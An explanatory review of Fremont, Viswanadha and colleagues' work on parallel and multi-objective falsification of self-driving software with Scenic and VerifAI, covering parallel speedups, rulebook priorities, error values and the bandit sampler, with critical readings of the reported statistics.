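# Daniel Fremont and colleagues on parallel and multi-objective falsification with Scenic and VerifAI

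## Searching for failures in simulation, and running the simulations in parallel

Falsification is the systematic search for test cases in which a system violates its specification. Engineers apply it to self-driving cars, aircraft and robots, usually in simulation, where a crash injures no one. They describe the situations they want to test and specify a requirement, for example that a car must keep a minimum distance from other vehicles. Software then picks situations, simulates them and records the ones in which the system violated the requirement, which are called counterexamples.

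This work uses two open-source tools, Scenic and VerifAI, both begun at the University of California, Berkeley. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language in which a program describes a distribution over scenes and behaviours instead of one fixed scene. VerifAI is a Python toolkit that samples test cases, has them simulated, scores the results and uses the scores to guide the search. Companies including Boeing, Meta, Deutsche Bahn and Toyota use Scenic, according to UCSC OSPO's *Scenic*, a list of student projects from the open-source office at UC Santa Cruz.

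Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, extended these tools, which had been slow at falsification and could pursue only one requirement at a time. The extended VerifAI could run several simulations at once and use the newer version of Scenic, in which cars and pedestrians react to one another during a simulation. It could also search for violations of several requirements, ranked by priority in a rulebook, using a new method called the multi-armed bandit sampler.

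Four of the five authors, Kesav Viswanadha, Edward Kim, Francis Indaheng and Sanjit Seshia, worked at Berkeley, while Daniel Fremont, listed fourth, worked at UC Santa Cruz. The paper does not specify individual contributions, so it is safest to credit the group. Fremont's part in the underlying tools is much clearer. Scenic's *Credits* lists him as the language's main maintainer, and he was one of the designers of VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*. For the 2021 extensions, the little evidence available points to Berkeley. Their manual was on a documentation branch with Viswanadha's name on it, and Indaheng's GitHub account hosted the test scenarios. Kim (2023) made the work a chapter of a doctoral dissertation, *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming*, with Fremont on the committee.

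### A left turn, from program to error table

In one of Viswanadha and colleagues' test scenarios, a car turns left at a four-way intersection, with no green arrow to protect it, while another car comes straight on from the opposite direction. The turning car is the ego vehicle, the field's name for the vehicle under test.

A Scenic program for this situation places the two cars and gives them behaviours. Dreossi and colleagues published part of a similar program, which reconstructs a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turning left hit an autonomous car going straight. The phrase "Car on leftTurnLane.median" puts the turning car at a random point on the centre line of its lane. Another line puts one of the cars blocking the view somewhere between 5 and 8 metres behind another.

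The family of situations that such a program describes is called an abstract scenario. Fixing every open value gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. The open values span the feature space. In one set of plots, Kim uses three features: the ego vehicle's speed, a distance to the intersection and a hesitation time. VerifAI searches over quantities like these and lets the simulator generate the camera pixels, which keeps the search space small and the results readable.

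To run one test, VerifAI draws a concrete scenario and Scenic sends its starting state to the simulator. At each time step, the simulator returns the state of the world, Scenic computes what each scripted object does next, and the simulator advances everything by one step. A Scenic program can therefore make an oncoming car brake when the ego vehicle gets close. The trajectory is the record of what every object did from start to finish.

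A function called the monitor then turns the trajectory into a number. Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, a tutorial with Fremont among its presenters, give the usual recipe for a distance rule: subtract the required distance from the actual one and take the smallest value over the whole run. With a required distance of 5 metres, the score of a trajectory $x$ of duration $T$ is

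$$\rho(x) = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \bigl(d(t) - 5\bigr),$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance between the two cars at time $t$. If the oncoming car never comes nearer than 7.2 metres, the score is 2.2 and the ego vehicle passes. If the closest approach is 3.5 metres, the score is −1.5 and the test is a counterexample. A score of 0.1 is a pass too, but only just, and a search method can use that to look for something worse nearby.

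VerifAI writes each counterexample into the error table, with one row per failure and one column per feature, so engineers can look for what the failures have in common. In one of the tests by Dreossi and colleagues, a car had to steer round a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. The search found a case few people would have thought to test, in which the neural network failed to detect the cones because the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lane too late and crashed.

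### Between proof and random testing

One counterexample shows that the simulated system can fail, but a search that finds none may have missed failures between the points it tried. Only a proof would cover every case that the model of the system and its surroundings allows. On a research page at UC Santa Cruz, Fremont describes verification as mathematically proving that a system satisfies its specification, and principled testing as the approach for systems where full verification is intractable. Driving software that relies on neural networks mostly falls in the second group. Dreossi and colleagues point out that it is extremely hard to specify formally what a perception network should do, so VerifAI checks the behaviour of the whole car instead. Work on proof also continues, and *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework for probabilistic verification of systems with learned components.

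The simplest way to look for counterexamples is random testing, which means drawing scenarios from the distribution until one fails. This is sometimes enough, as when Dreossi and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings on a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart, and 38 of them made it fail. But if one scenario in a million fails and each simulation takes a minute, a single simulator needs almost two years, on average, to find the first failure. That is why it helps to choose tests more cleverly. In VerifAI, a component called the sampler chooses the tests. A sampler can be passive, meaning it ignores earlier results, or active, meaning it learns from them.

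The Halton sampler is passive. It spreads its points evenly by cutting each feature's range into ever finer parts, whereas random draws leave clumps and gaps. For the first feature, it goes to 1/2 of the range, then 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on. If that feature is the ego vehicle's speed and can lie between 10 and 20, the first three tests use 15, 12.5 and 17.5. For the second feature, the sampler works in thirds (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9), and each further feature uses the next prime number in the same way. The sequence involves no randomness, so it is the same every time.

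The cross-entropy sampler, which is active, divides the range of each feature into equal buckets. It draws from them according to a set of probabilities, which it shifts towards the buckets where failures turned up. If the left turn goes wrong mostly at speeds above 18, the sampler tests those speeds more and more often. Kim reports that, as expected, the cross-entropy sampler tended to find the most counterexamples but concentrated on the smallest part of the feature space, so many of its failures resembled one another. The Halton sampler covered the most of the feature space and found the fewest counterexamples.

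### Several simulators, one error table

Whichever sampler is used, simulation takes most of the time. Viswanadha and colleagues say that some scenarios take a minute or more per simulation, which limits one simulator to 1,440 tests a day. Choosing a test and scoring a trajectory take little time by comparison. Since no simulation depends on the outcome of another, the obvious remedy is to run several in parallel.

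The group ran the simulations in parallel with Ray, a Python library that distributes heavy computations over separate processes. Each worker process has its own copy of the simulator and its own connection to Scenic. The connections carry data in both directions because the scripted cars have to respond to what happens during the run. A monitor scores each finished trajectory, and all the results go back to a single falsifier with one error table, so an active sampler can learn from the failures that every worker finds.

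Kim describes a change to VerifAI's code that made this possible. The function nextSample used to both take in the latest result and choose the next test, so when several simulations were running, the sampler had to wait for all of them to finish before it could update itself. The group split nextSample into getSample, which provides a test whenever a worker is free, and update, which takes in a result whenever one arrives. A worker that finishes early no longer has to wait for the slowest one.

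VerifAI still supports parallel falsification. As its current manual explains in *Running Falsification in Parallel*, the user installs Ray and replaces generic_falsifier with generic_parallel_falsifier in the code. The num_workers setting fixes the number of simulations that run at once, which is five by default. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* covers rulebooks and the bandit sampler. Scenic and VerifAI both had new releases in May 2026, according to PyPI, the public index of Python software. The UC Santa Cruz project list, with Fremont as a mentor, describes VerifAI's documentation and infrastructure as "relatively poor compared to Scenic". It also proposes parallel simulation as a project for Scenic itself, so the 2021 work evidently did not meet this need for people who use Scenic without VerifAI's falsifier.

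### Seven scenarios, half an hour each

To measure the gain from running simulations in parallel, the group wrote a library of Scenic programs based on the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's list of typical pre-crash situations, and selected seven. They ran the falsifier on each program for 30 minutes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, first with one simulation at a time and then with five workers. They capped each simulation at 300 time steps, about 30 seconds. In every simulation, the centre of the ego vehicle was required to stay at least 5 metres from the centres of other vehicles.

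The speedup in the table is the number of simulations the parallel run finished divided by the number the serial run finished, averaged over the Halton and cross-entropy samplers. The next column gives the width of a confidence interval in the parallel run as a fraction of its width in the serial run, and the last column is a check on that figure.

| Scenario | Speedup | Interval width ratio | 1/√speedup |
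|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ego goes straight, oncoming car turns left across its path | 3.96 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2. Ego turns left across the path of an oncoming car | 4.27 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3. Ego changes lane to pass a car, then returns | 3.87 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 4. A car behind changes lane to pass the ego, then returns | 4.27 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 5. Ego tries to pass, but the other car speeds up | 2.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
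| 6. Pedestrian crosses unexpectedly, ego must stop | 3.26 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 7. Pedestrian crosses, ego and another car must stop | 5.04 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The mean speedup is about 3.9, or 78 per cent of the ideal factor of five, which is good for a change that requires one line of code and some hardware. The paper summarises the speedup as 3-5x, which slightly overstates the result for scenario 5.

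Scenario 7 is odd in the other direction, because five workers ran more than five times as many simulations as one. The two runs probably did different work. A Scenic program can end a simulation early, for instance as soon as two cars collide, and Fremont and colleagues attribute the differences in sample counts between scenarios to such conditions. The speedup compares how many simulations fit into half an hour, not how long a fixed set of them takes. This hardly matters with the Halton sampler, since both runs go through the same sequence of points. But the cross-entropy sampler may choose quite different tests in the two runs, and if one run drifts towards tests that end quickly, its count rises even though no machine is working faster.

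Many of the simulations were probably short. The scale on Kim's chart of simulation counts goes up to 1,200 per run. Five workers running for half an hour have 150 minutes between them, so a count near 1,200 would mean less than ten seconds per simulation. The experiment may therefore provide little evidence about the slow, minute-long simulations that motivated the design. Fixed overhead, such as resetting the simulator, takes up a smaller share of the time in those simulations, so the speedup could well be better.

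The 5-metre rule is also questionable. The paper describes violations as approximately collisions or near-collisions, which is reasonable for the left turn but fits overtaking poorly. A standard US highway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so when one car safely passes another in the next lane, their centres come within 5 metres of each other. In scenarios 3 to 5, the rule would seem to count an ordinary pass as a failure. It is also unclear how a rule about other vehicles applies to scenario 6, whose description has a pedestrian and no second car. These problems don't affect the speedups, but they are a reason not to read the counterexample counts as crash counts. The paper also doesn't name the software that drove the ego vehicle in these seven scenarios, so the counts can't be used to judge any particular product.

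### Precision and coverage

Viswanadha and colleagues wanted to show that the parallel runs explored the feature space more thoroughly as well as finishing more tests. Their measure was a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability that a randomly generated scenario is unsafe. They used the method of Clopper and Pearson, which works from the number of tests and the number of failures. For $n$ tests, of which a fraction $p$ fail, the width is roughly

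$$w \approx 2 \times 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the parallel run completes $S$ times as many tests and about the same fraction fail, the interval's width should be multiplied by $1/\sqrt{S}$. As the last column of the table shows, five of the seven ratios agree with this prediction to within 0.01, and the largest gap, in scenario 4, is 0.05. Gaps of this size are unsurprising, because the speedups average two samplers while the intervals use Halton alone, and because the fraction of failures can differ between runs. The interval ratios are therefore mostly the speedups in another form, and add almost no independent evidence.

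The authors go on to read the halved interval as "double the coverage of the search space". I̶t̶ This does not follow.

 

If 20 of 100 tests fail, the interval for the failure probability runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. If 80 of 400 fail, it runs from about 16 to 24 per cent, half as wide. The second experiment estimates the failure probability more precisely, but the formula does not depend on where the tests lie in the feature space. A sampler that put all 400 tests in one corner of that space would produce the same interval if 80 of them failed.

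"Double" does not fit the more obvious meanings of coverage either. The number of scenarios tried went up about fourfold. Four times as many points would halve the typical gap between neighbouring points with two features, but cut it by 37 per cent with three and by only 13 per cent with ten. In *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat falsification and the estimation of failure probability as separate techniques, and the interval is part of the second. Kim's dissertation repeats the seven speedups but omits the interval ratios, although the table's caption still mentions them.

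The Clopper–Pearson interval also assumes independent random draws. Fremont and colleagues therefore left out the cross-entropy sampler, which concentrates on failures and so inflates their share, but they kept the Halton sampler as "an approximation of random sampling". Halton points are evenly spread because they are not independent. Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, explains that evenly spread points can give a far more accurate average than random ones, but that it is much harder to tell how accurate the average is. The published intervals may well be too wide, but the formula does not give their true confidence level.

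Owen's *A randomized Halton algorithm in R* (2017) remedies this by randomising the points so that each one is uniformly distributed while the set as a whole stays even. The method would suit a parallel system. Five workers could each run an independently randomised Halton sequence, and the spread of their five failure rates would indicate the error. Owen notes that, for a fixed total number of points, more sequences mean fewer points in each, but also reports that simple intervals from such repeats have proved surprisingly reliable.

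Running simulations in parallel may also make active samplers less effective per test. This follows from the design, though the 2021 experiment does not isolate the effect. When one of five workers becomes free, the cross-entropy sampler chooses its next test without the results of up to four others that are still running. A serial sampler has every earlier result, so it should do at least as well on average for the same number of tests. Google's *Quasi-random search*, part of a guide to tuning machine-learning models, similarly advises that Bayesian optimisation, another active method, becomes much more attractive when only a few trials can run in parallel and many can run in sequence. The loss is probably small with five workers and hundreds of tests, but it might not be with a hundred workers. Measuring it would mean comparing the counterexamples found after equal numbers of simulations,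 over several repeated runs, whereas Viswanadha and colleagues compare runs of equal length in time.

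## Ranking requirements by priority with rulebooks

The seven speed tests used one requirement, the 5-metre rule. A real car has many requirements, and sometimes it cannot meet them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. Most people would want the car to cross the line. But if the test is "no collision and no line crossing", the car fails whether it hits the obstacle or crosses the line, and the result doesn't show that the collision is much worse.

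A test like this also fails almost everything. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), a study from the self-driving company Motional, simulated 576 drives and scored each against 14 rules. The car broke four rules per drive on average and broke none in only about 4 per cent of drives. The team had picked situations that force trade-offs, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic. But falsification looks for the same kind of situation, where a pass-or-fail verdict is of little use.

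### Rules with scores and priorities

Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, another self-driving company, and developed the rulebook to define what its cars should do. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives a trajectory a number, which is zero if the car complied and higher for worse violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they suggest using the time spent over the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. A function could instead return 1 whenever the car goes over the limit, but then a second at 46 km/h would count the same as a minute at 90. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

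The rulebook also ranks the rules. Viswanadha and colleagues represent it as a directed acyclic graph with one node per objective. An arrow from collision avoidance to lane keeping means that collision avoidance matters more. An objective also outranks any other objective it leads to through a chain of arrows, and "acyclic" means that no chain leads back to its start. The order is partial because the rulebook does not rank two objectives that no chain connects. In VerifAI, the user writes one line of Python per arrow. For example, `priority_graph.add_edge(0, 2)` puts objective 0 above objective 2.

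The 2021 version differs from the original in two ways. Its scores are reversed, so lower is worse and a negative score is a violation. It also doesn't allow two rules to have the same rank, because that would amount to arrows in both directions between them, which an acyclic graph cannot contain. Censi and colleagues allow equal ranks and let the user merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with chosen weights.

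### Comparing two trajectories

Let $\rho_i(x)$ be the score of trajectory $x$ on objective $i$, and let $\rho_j >_R \rho_i$ mean that objective $j$ has priority over objective $i$. Viswanadha and colleagues' comparison rule is then

$$x_1 \succeq x_2 \iff \forall i\,\Bigl(\rho_i(x_2) < \rho_i(x_1) \Rightarrow \exists j\,\bigl(\rho_j >_R \rho_i \,\wedge\, \rho_j(x_1) < \rho_j(x_2)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

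A trajectory $x_1$ is at least as bad as $x_2$ if, for every objective on which $x_2$ scores lower, $x_1$ scores lower on some objective with higher priority. The paper uses the strict symbol $\succ$, but the relation is not strict, because two trajectories with identical scores satisfy the condition in both directions.

For example, a rulebook might rank avoiding collisions above both keeping to the lane and making progress, without ranking those two against each other. Each of the three objectives scores −1 if the car violates it and 0 otherwise.

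Suppose that in one test the car hits another vehicle but stays in its lane and reaches its destination. In a second test it hits nothing, but drifts out of its lane and then gets stuck. The second test scores lower on lane keeping and progress, but the first scores lower on collision avoidance, which has priority over both, so the first is at least as bad. The reverse does not hold because no requirement ranks above collision avoidance, so the crash is strictly worse than the two lesser violations together.

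A trajectory in which the car only leaves its lane and one in which it only gets stuck are incomparable, so the search keeps both. For the lane violation to be at least as bad, it would need a lower score on a requirement that outranks progress. Only collision avoidance does, and neither car crashed. The same reasoning applies in the other direction.

Censi and colleagues treat such gaps as useful. In one of their examples, a car can pass an obstacle too closely within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If lane keeping and clearance are unranked, the rulebook permits either choice. The developers then add an arrow to rank one rule above the other. In Censi and colleagues' planning experiments, the car stayed in its lane or crossed the boundary depending on which rule ranked higher. A car on the road has to choose, so its developers must eventually rank such rules, but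 a tester can report both failures without ranking them.

The change of scale in the 2021 version causes a problem. Censi and colleagues' scores stop at zero, so all compliant trajectories tie on a rule. In the 2021 version, a score such as "distance minus 5 metres" keeps rising above zero. Because distance has priority, the comparison rule, read literally, would make a run with a closest approach of 7.1 metres worse than a run with 7.2 metres, even if the car in the second run left its lane. Both distances are safe, so the lane violation ought to determine which run is worse. The bandit sampler avoids the problem because it first reduces each score to violated or not violated.

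### Weighted sums and the error value

A more familiar way to combine objectives is to give each one a weight and add up the weights of those the car violates. With weights of 3 for collision, 2 for lane keeping and 2 for progress, the crash scores 3 and the two lesser violations together score 4, which reverses the rulebook's ranking. Raising the collision weight to 5 would fix this example, but if the sum also counts the degree of each violation, a long enough drift out of the lane will still outweigh a crash.

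Helou and colleagues trained a logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum with weights learned from people's votes, to classify which of two drives was more reasonable. In one pair, it rated hitting a pedestrian as more reasonable than hitting a vehicle, although 29 of 34 people had chosen the opposite. Their rulebook matched the majority's choice because it gave pedestrian collisions the highest priority.

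A single number is still convenient for a search method that has to learn how bad each result was. Chang, Xu and colleagues, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, introduced one in 2024 as part of their work on priorities that change during a drive. An objective with $m$ objectives below it gets the weight $2^m$. The error value of a trajectory is the sum of the weights of the objectives it violates:

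$$e(x) = \sum_{i:\,\rho_i(x)<0} 2^{m_i}.$$

Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives a value between 0 and 1. In the example, collision avoidance has two objectives below it and a weight of 4, while lane keeping and progress each have a weight of 1.

| Violated objectives | Weighted sum (3, 2, 2) | Error value |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 3 | 4 |
| Lane keeping and progress | 4 | 2 |
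| Lane keeping | 2 | 1 |
| Progress | 2 | 1 |

Because the weights are powers of two, each objective outweighs all those below it combined. With five objectives in a single chain, violating the lower four gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, while violating only the top one gives 16.

The drawback is that the error value also ranks objectives that the rulebook leaves unranked. Suppose A has priority over C, and B is unranked against both. A has one objective below it and weighs 2, while B weighs 1. Violating A therefore counts as twice as bad as violating B, although nobody decided that A matters more. If someone adds two comfort rules below A, its weight rises to 8 while B's stays at 1. The weight thus depends partly on how finely the rulebook divides the less important objectives.

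The error value also ignores severity, since a scrape and a high-speed crash both add the full collision weight. Chang and colleagues state that a trajectory that violates the rulebook more always has the higher error value. This is true if each objective is either violated or not, but it can fail under their definition of "more", which uses the graded scores. For example, a hard crash within the lane is worse under the comparison rule than a gentle crash in which the car also leaves its lane, because the hard crash scores lower on the top objective. But the hard crash has an error value of 4, and the gentle crash has an error value of 5.

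### Who decides the priorities

Rulebooks make priorities explicit, but someone still has to choose them. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They put human safety first but considered the order of the other rule groups open to discussion. They wanted regulators rather than engineers to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

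In one of their experiments, changing a single priority in the rulebook changed which vehicle a car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, making a collision unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake before the impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault above those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

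Helou and colleagues tested a rulebook against human judgment. They showed 65 people pairs of videos of a car handling the same situation in two ways, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The team combined the resulting 40,560 votes into one verdict for each of the 1,682 pairs. Experts had written the rulebook without seeing the votes. It could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because one drive passed too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to one on the right. It matched the human verdict on 78.9 per cent of the rest.

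Some of the rulebook's errors came from strict priority. In one pair, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side higher, so it favored the close pass, but all 14 people preferred the slight straying. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a high-priority rule below some threshold. That would help here, but someone would also have to choose the thresholds.

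### ScenicRules and its 19 objectives

In February 2026, Seshia's group at Berkeley and researchers at Iowa State University released ScenicRules, a benchmark for driving systems that combines rulebooks with Scenic programs. Fremont was not among the authors. The benchmark has 19 objectives, from avoiding collisions to limiting jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Ranking them pair by pair would take 171 decisions, so the researchers sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Users can reorder the groups for different situations, for example by putting progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty. The software, described in ScenicRules' *Rulebooks*, again allows equal ranks. It has separate functions for the direct comparison and the error value, and the direct comparison can return "noncomparable".

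ScenicRules checks its rulebook against Helou and colleagues' data. In the procedure described under *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, the software scores both drives in a pair, applies the priorities and compares the result with the human verdict, with a separate category for pairs it cannot rank. Agreement was 80.9 per cent. The test left out progress and passenger comfort because the data did not suit them, so it covered 15 of the 19 objectives and provides no evidence about where the other four belong in the priority order.

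For comparison, the median annotator in Helou and colleagues' study agreed with the combined verdicts 84.1 per cent of the time. ScenicRules attributes much of its shortfall to disagreement among people. Disagreement does explain part of it, since the older rulebook, with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it could not rank, matched 57 per cent of verdicts where the votes were almost evenly split and 87 per cent where people largely agreed. But a rulebook could score higher than the median annotator, because one that captured the majority view perfectly would score 100 per cent. A gap of a few points can also reflect a clear difference, as about three quarters of the annotators did better than the older rulebook on the pairs they had judged.

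Agreement rose to between 85 and 86 per cent when ScenicRules tuned the order of the groups separately for each situation, keeping the safety-critical group at the top. This fits the paper's view that priorities depend on context, but the gain is probably overstated. The data contain only about 18 pairs per situation, and there are 24 ways to order the other four groups used in the test. ScenicRules appears to measure agreement on the same pairs it uses for tuning, in which case some of the improvement comes from fitting noise.

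The wording of a rule mattered at least as much as its rank. Adding up clearance violations instead of taking the largest one changed 292 verdicts and cut agreement from 81 to 71 per cent. Using the car's centre instead of its whole outline to judge whether it was on the correct side of the road changed 68 verdicts. Sorting nearby vehicles into front, left and right by the direction the car was facing, instead of its future path, changed 171 verdicts. This last variant also changed which rule decided the outcome in 584 pairs, often without changing the verdict.

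Sometimes changing a rule's priority hides a fault in the rule itself. In one situation, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default rulebook ranked a sudden lane change higher because it kept the required distance, but most people wanted the car to carry on, since the pedestrians had caused the violation. Tuning corrected the ranking by placing predictable driving above clearance. It might be better to separate violations the car causes from those others cause, as Censi and colleagues had done for collisions.

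### Why counting failures is not enough

ScenicRules then used the benchmark for falsification. Its 27 near-accident scenarios were based on collision reports filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, with a language model drafting the Scenic programs. Another 200 common scenarios, half with two other vehicles and half with a pedestrian as well, were selected from 4,848 possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions. For each of the 227 scenarios, the bandit sampler chose 30 tests per driving agent. The two agents, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, drove in the MetaDrive simulator.

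| Scenarios | Driving agent | Samples that break a rule | Mean normalised error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
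| Near-accident, with pedestrians | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The sampler was searching for failures, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would fail in ordinary driving. A test also counted as a counterexample if the agent broke just one of as many as 19 rules, some of which concern matters such as staying near the centre of the lane. When nearly every test is a counterexample, the number of counterexamples is a poor measure of how well an agent drives.

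In common scenarios without pedestrians, the learned agent broke a rule far more often than the rule-based one, but their mean error values were almost the same, so many of its extra failures were probably minor. In near-accident scenarios without pedestrians, the agents failed about equally often, but the rule-based agent's mean error value was nearly twice the learned agent's. Such comparisons only work between agents tested with the same rulebook. Chang and colleagues warn that normalised error values may not be comparable across rulebooks. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* lists separate rulebooks for scenarios with and without pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

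Ranking also helps with individual failures. In one scenario, the car goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left across its path. In one test, the car failed to yield and crashed, breaking the rules on collisions, clearance in front and time to collision. In another, it swerved out of the way and broke the rules on staying on the road, on the correct side and in its lane. The car broke three rules in each test, but an engineer would want to look at the crash first.

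## Choosing the next test when there are several objectives

An engineer can use a rulebook to tell which of two failures is worse, and a search method can use the same ranking to decide what to test next. VerifAI's active samplers could use only one score until 2021, when Viswanadha and colleagues added the multi-armed bandit sampler. According to VerifAI's manual, the new sampler was also meant to make the search less sensitive to its first few results, which can keep a cross-entropy search in one region. Users select it by adding `param verifaiSamplerType = 'mab'` to the Scenic program.

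### A slot machine for every bucket

The multi-armed bandit problem is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler has a limited number of plays on several machines with unknown average payouts and wants to win as much as possible. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but every play on a poor machine costs money. The upper confidence bound rule scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more it is played, and the gambler plays the machine with the highest score. A machine with few plays might still be very good, so the bonus keeps its score high until more plays show otherwise.

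In the 2021 sampler, the machines are ranges of feature values and the payout is a failure. The search goes as follows:

1. Split the range of each feature into equal buckets, as the cross-entropy sampler does.
2. Try every bucket once. Each test uses one bucket per feature, so ten tests can cover ten buckets for every feature.
3. For each feature, score all the buckets, take the one with the highest score and draw a value at random from inside it. Break ties at random.
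4. Simulate the test, reduce each objective to violated or not violated, update the counts and return to step 3.

The score of bucket $j$ at step $t$ is

$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the bucket's failure rate and $T_j$ is the number of tests that have used it.

Suppose that at $t = 100$ one speed bucket has produced 20 failures in 40 visits and another has produced 1 failure in 5 visits. The first scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98 and the second scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the sampler tries the second despite its lower failure rate. If the next seven tests there all pass, its score drops to 0.97 and the first bucket is ahead again.

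With several objectives, the sampler keeps a list of the worst combinations of violated objectives found so far, according to the rulebook, and counts the failures in each bucket separately for each combination. When a test produces a worse combination, the sampler deletes the less serious ones it replaces, along with their counts. If neither of two combinations is worse, the sampler keeps both and adds their counts together. It ignores the size of a violation because, as Kim explains, an exact set of distances would probably never occur twice, so every count would stay at one.

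On the seven scenarios used in the speed tests, the bandit sampler found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy but more than Halton, and its tests were more spread out than cross-entropy's. The evidence for this spread is a set of scatter plots, with no numerical measure of diversity. The bandit sampler did less well in the later tests on Apollo.

### Slips in the printed algorithm

One sentence in the 2021 paper could mislead anyone implementing its sampler. It says that the upper confidence bound rule picks the arm that "minimizes" $Q_j$, which would favour buckets with few failures and many visits. The step-by-step algorithm instead picks the arm that maximizes $Q_j$, and Kim's dissertation corrects the sentence.

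A second slip could greatly change the search. The text defines $\hat{\mu}_j$ as the proportion of counterexamples in a bucket, but the algorithm, in both the paper and the dissertation, adds up the raw counts. With raw counts, the two buckets in the example would score 20.48 and 2.36, and the sampler would choose the first. Even a bucket with a single visit gets a bonus of only about 3 at $t = 100$, so a bucket with a lead of four or five failures would rarely be overtaken, and the sampler would explore very little.

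The update step has a problem too. Read literally, it would delete a combination's counts each time that combination came up again, because the comparison rule also holds between identical results. Deletion makes sense only for strictly worse results.

For their formula, Viswanadha and colleagues cite a paper on a different problem. In *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) want to estimate the average of every arm equally well. Their methods use an upper bound on each arm's variance and play the arms with more variable results more often. A bucket where every test fails has no variance, so these methods would seldom return to it. They would suit an engineer who wants to know the failure rate in each region. The formula in the 2021 paper is the standard rule for collecting as much reward as possible, which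 fits a search for failures better.

The standard rule's known performance guarantees assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. They don't carry over here, because the failure rate at a given speed depends on the hesitation times the sampler is choosing at that point in the search, and because the counts restart whenever a worse failure appears.

### One feature at a time

The sampler chooses the bucket for each feature separately, so with three features and five buckets each, it tracks 15 buckets instead of 125 combinations. But it can miss failures that depend on a combination of feature values.

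Suppose the ego vehicle crashes only if it is fast and hesitates for a long time, or if it is slow and hesitates briefly. If the tests cover the four combinations evenly, half the tests fail at each speed and at each hesitation time. All the buckets then have the same failure rate, so the two dangerous combinations can't be identified from the counts.

The sampler can also combine feature values from unrelated failures. The best speed bucket may score well because of one kind of crash and the best hesitation bucket because of another, and a test that combines the two may be safe. Viswanadha and colleagues suggest that future work analyse the covariance of the features to see which ones a sampler should choose jointly.

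### Five cars at an intersection

To test the search with several objectives, the group placed the ego vehicle and five other cars at random positions around a four-way intersection. All six drove towards the intersection and then went straight or turned. The ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from each of the other cars, which gave five objectives, one per car. The group tried three rulebooks and counted how many objectives the search could falsify in the same simulation.

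| Rulebook | One simulation at a time | Five workers |
|---|---|---|
| All five objectives in a single chain | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial order | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| No priorities | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The group also merged the five rules into one objective that counted a test as a failure only if the ego vehicle broke all five. The cross-entropy sampler found no counterexamples to it.

Priorities would plausibly help because, when they form a chain, they rank any two different combinations of violations, so one combination at a time gets all the credit. Without priorities, breaking the rules for cars 1 and 2 is neither better nor worse than breaking the rules for cars 3 and 4. As many as ten such combinations can be on the list at once, and they may pull the search in different directions.

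But the experiment is weak evidence for this. Nothing made car 1 more important than car 5, so the five rules were interchangeable and the ranking only gave the search an arbitrary order to work in. The results differ by one objective in each column, and the paper reports no repeated runs, although the starting positions were random.

Kim's account raises a more serious doubt. Kim reports that all three samplers, including Halton, falsified four and five objectives with priorities and three and four without them. But Halton runs the same sequence of tests regardless of the rulebook. If its figures also rose by one with priorities, the cause must have been something other than a better-guided search, such as a difference in how many tests finished in the half hour. If they did not rise, the dissertation misreports Halton's results.

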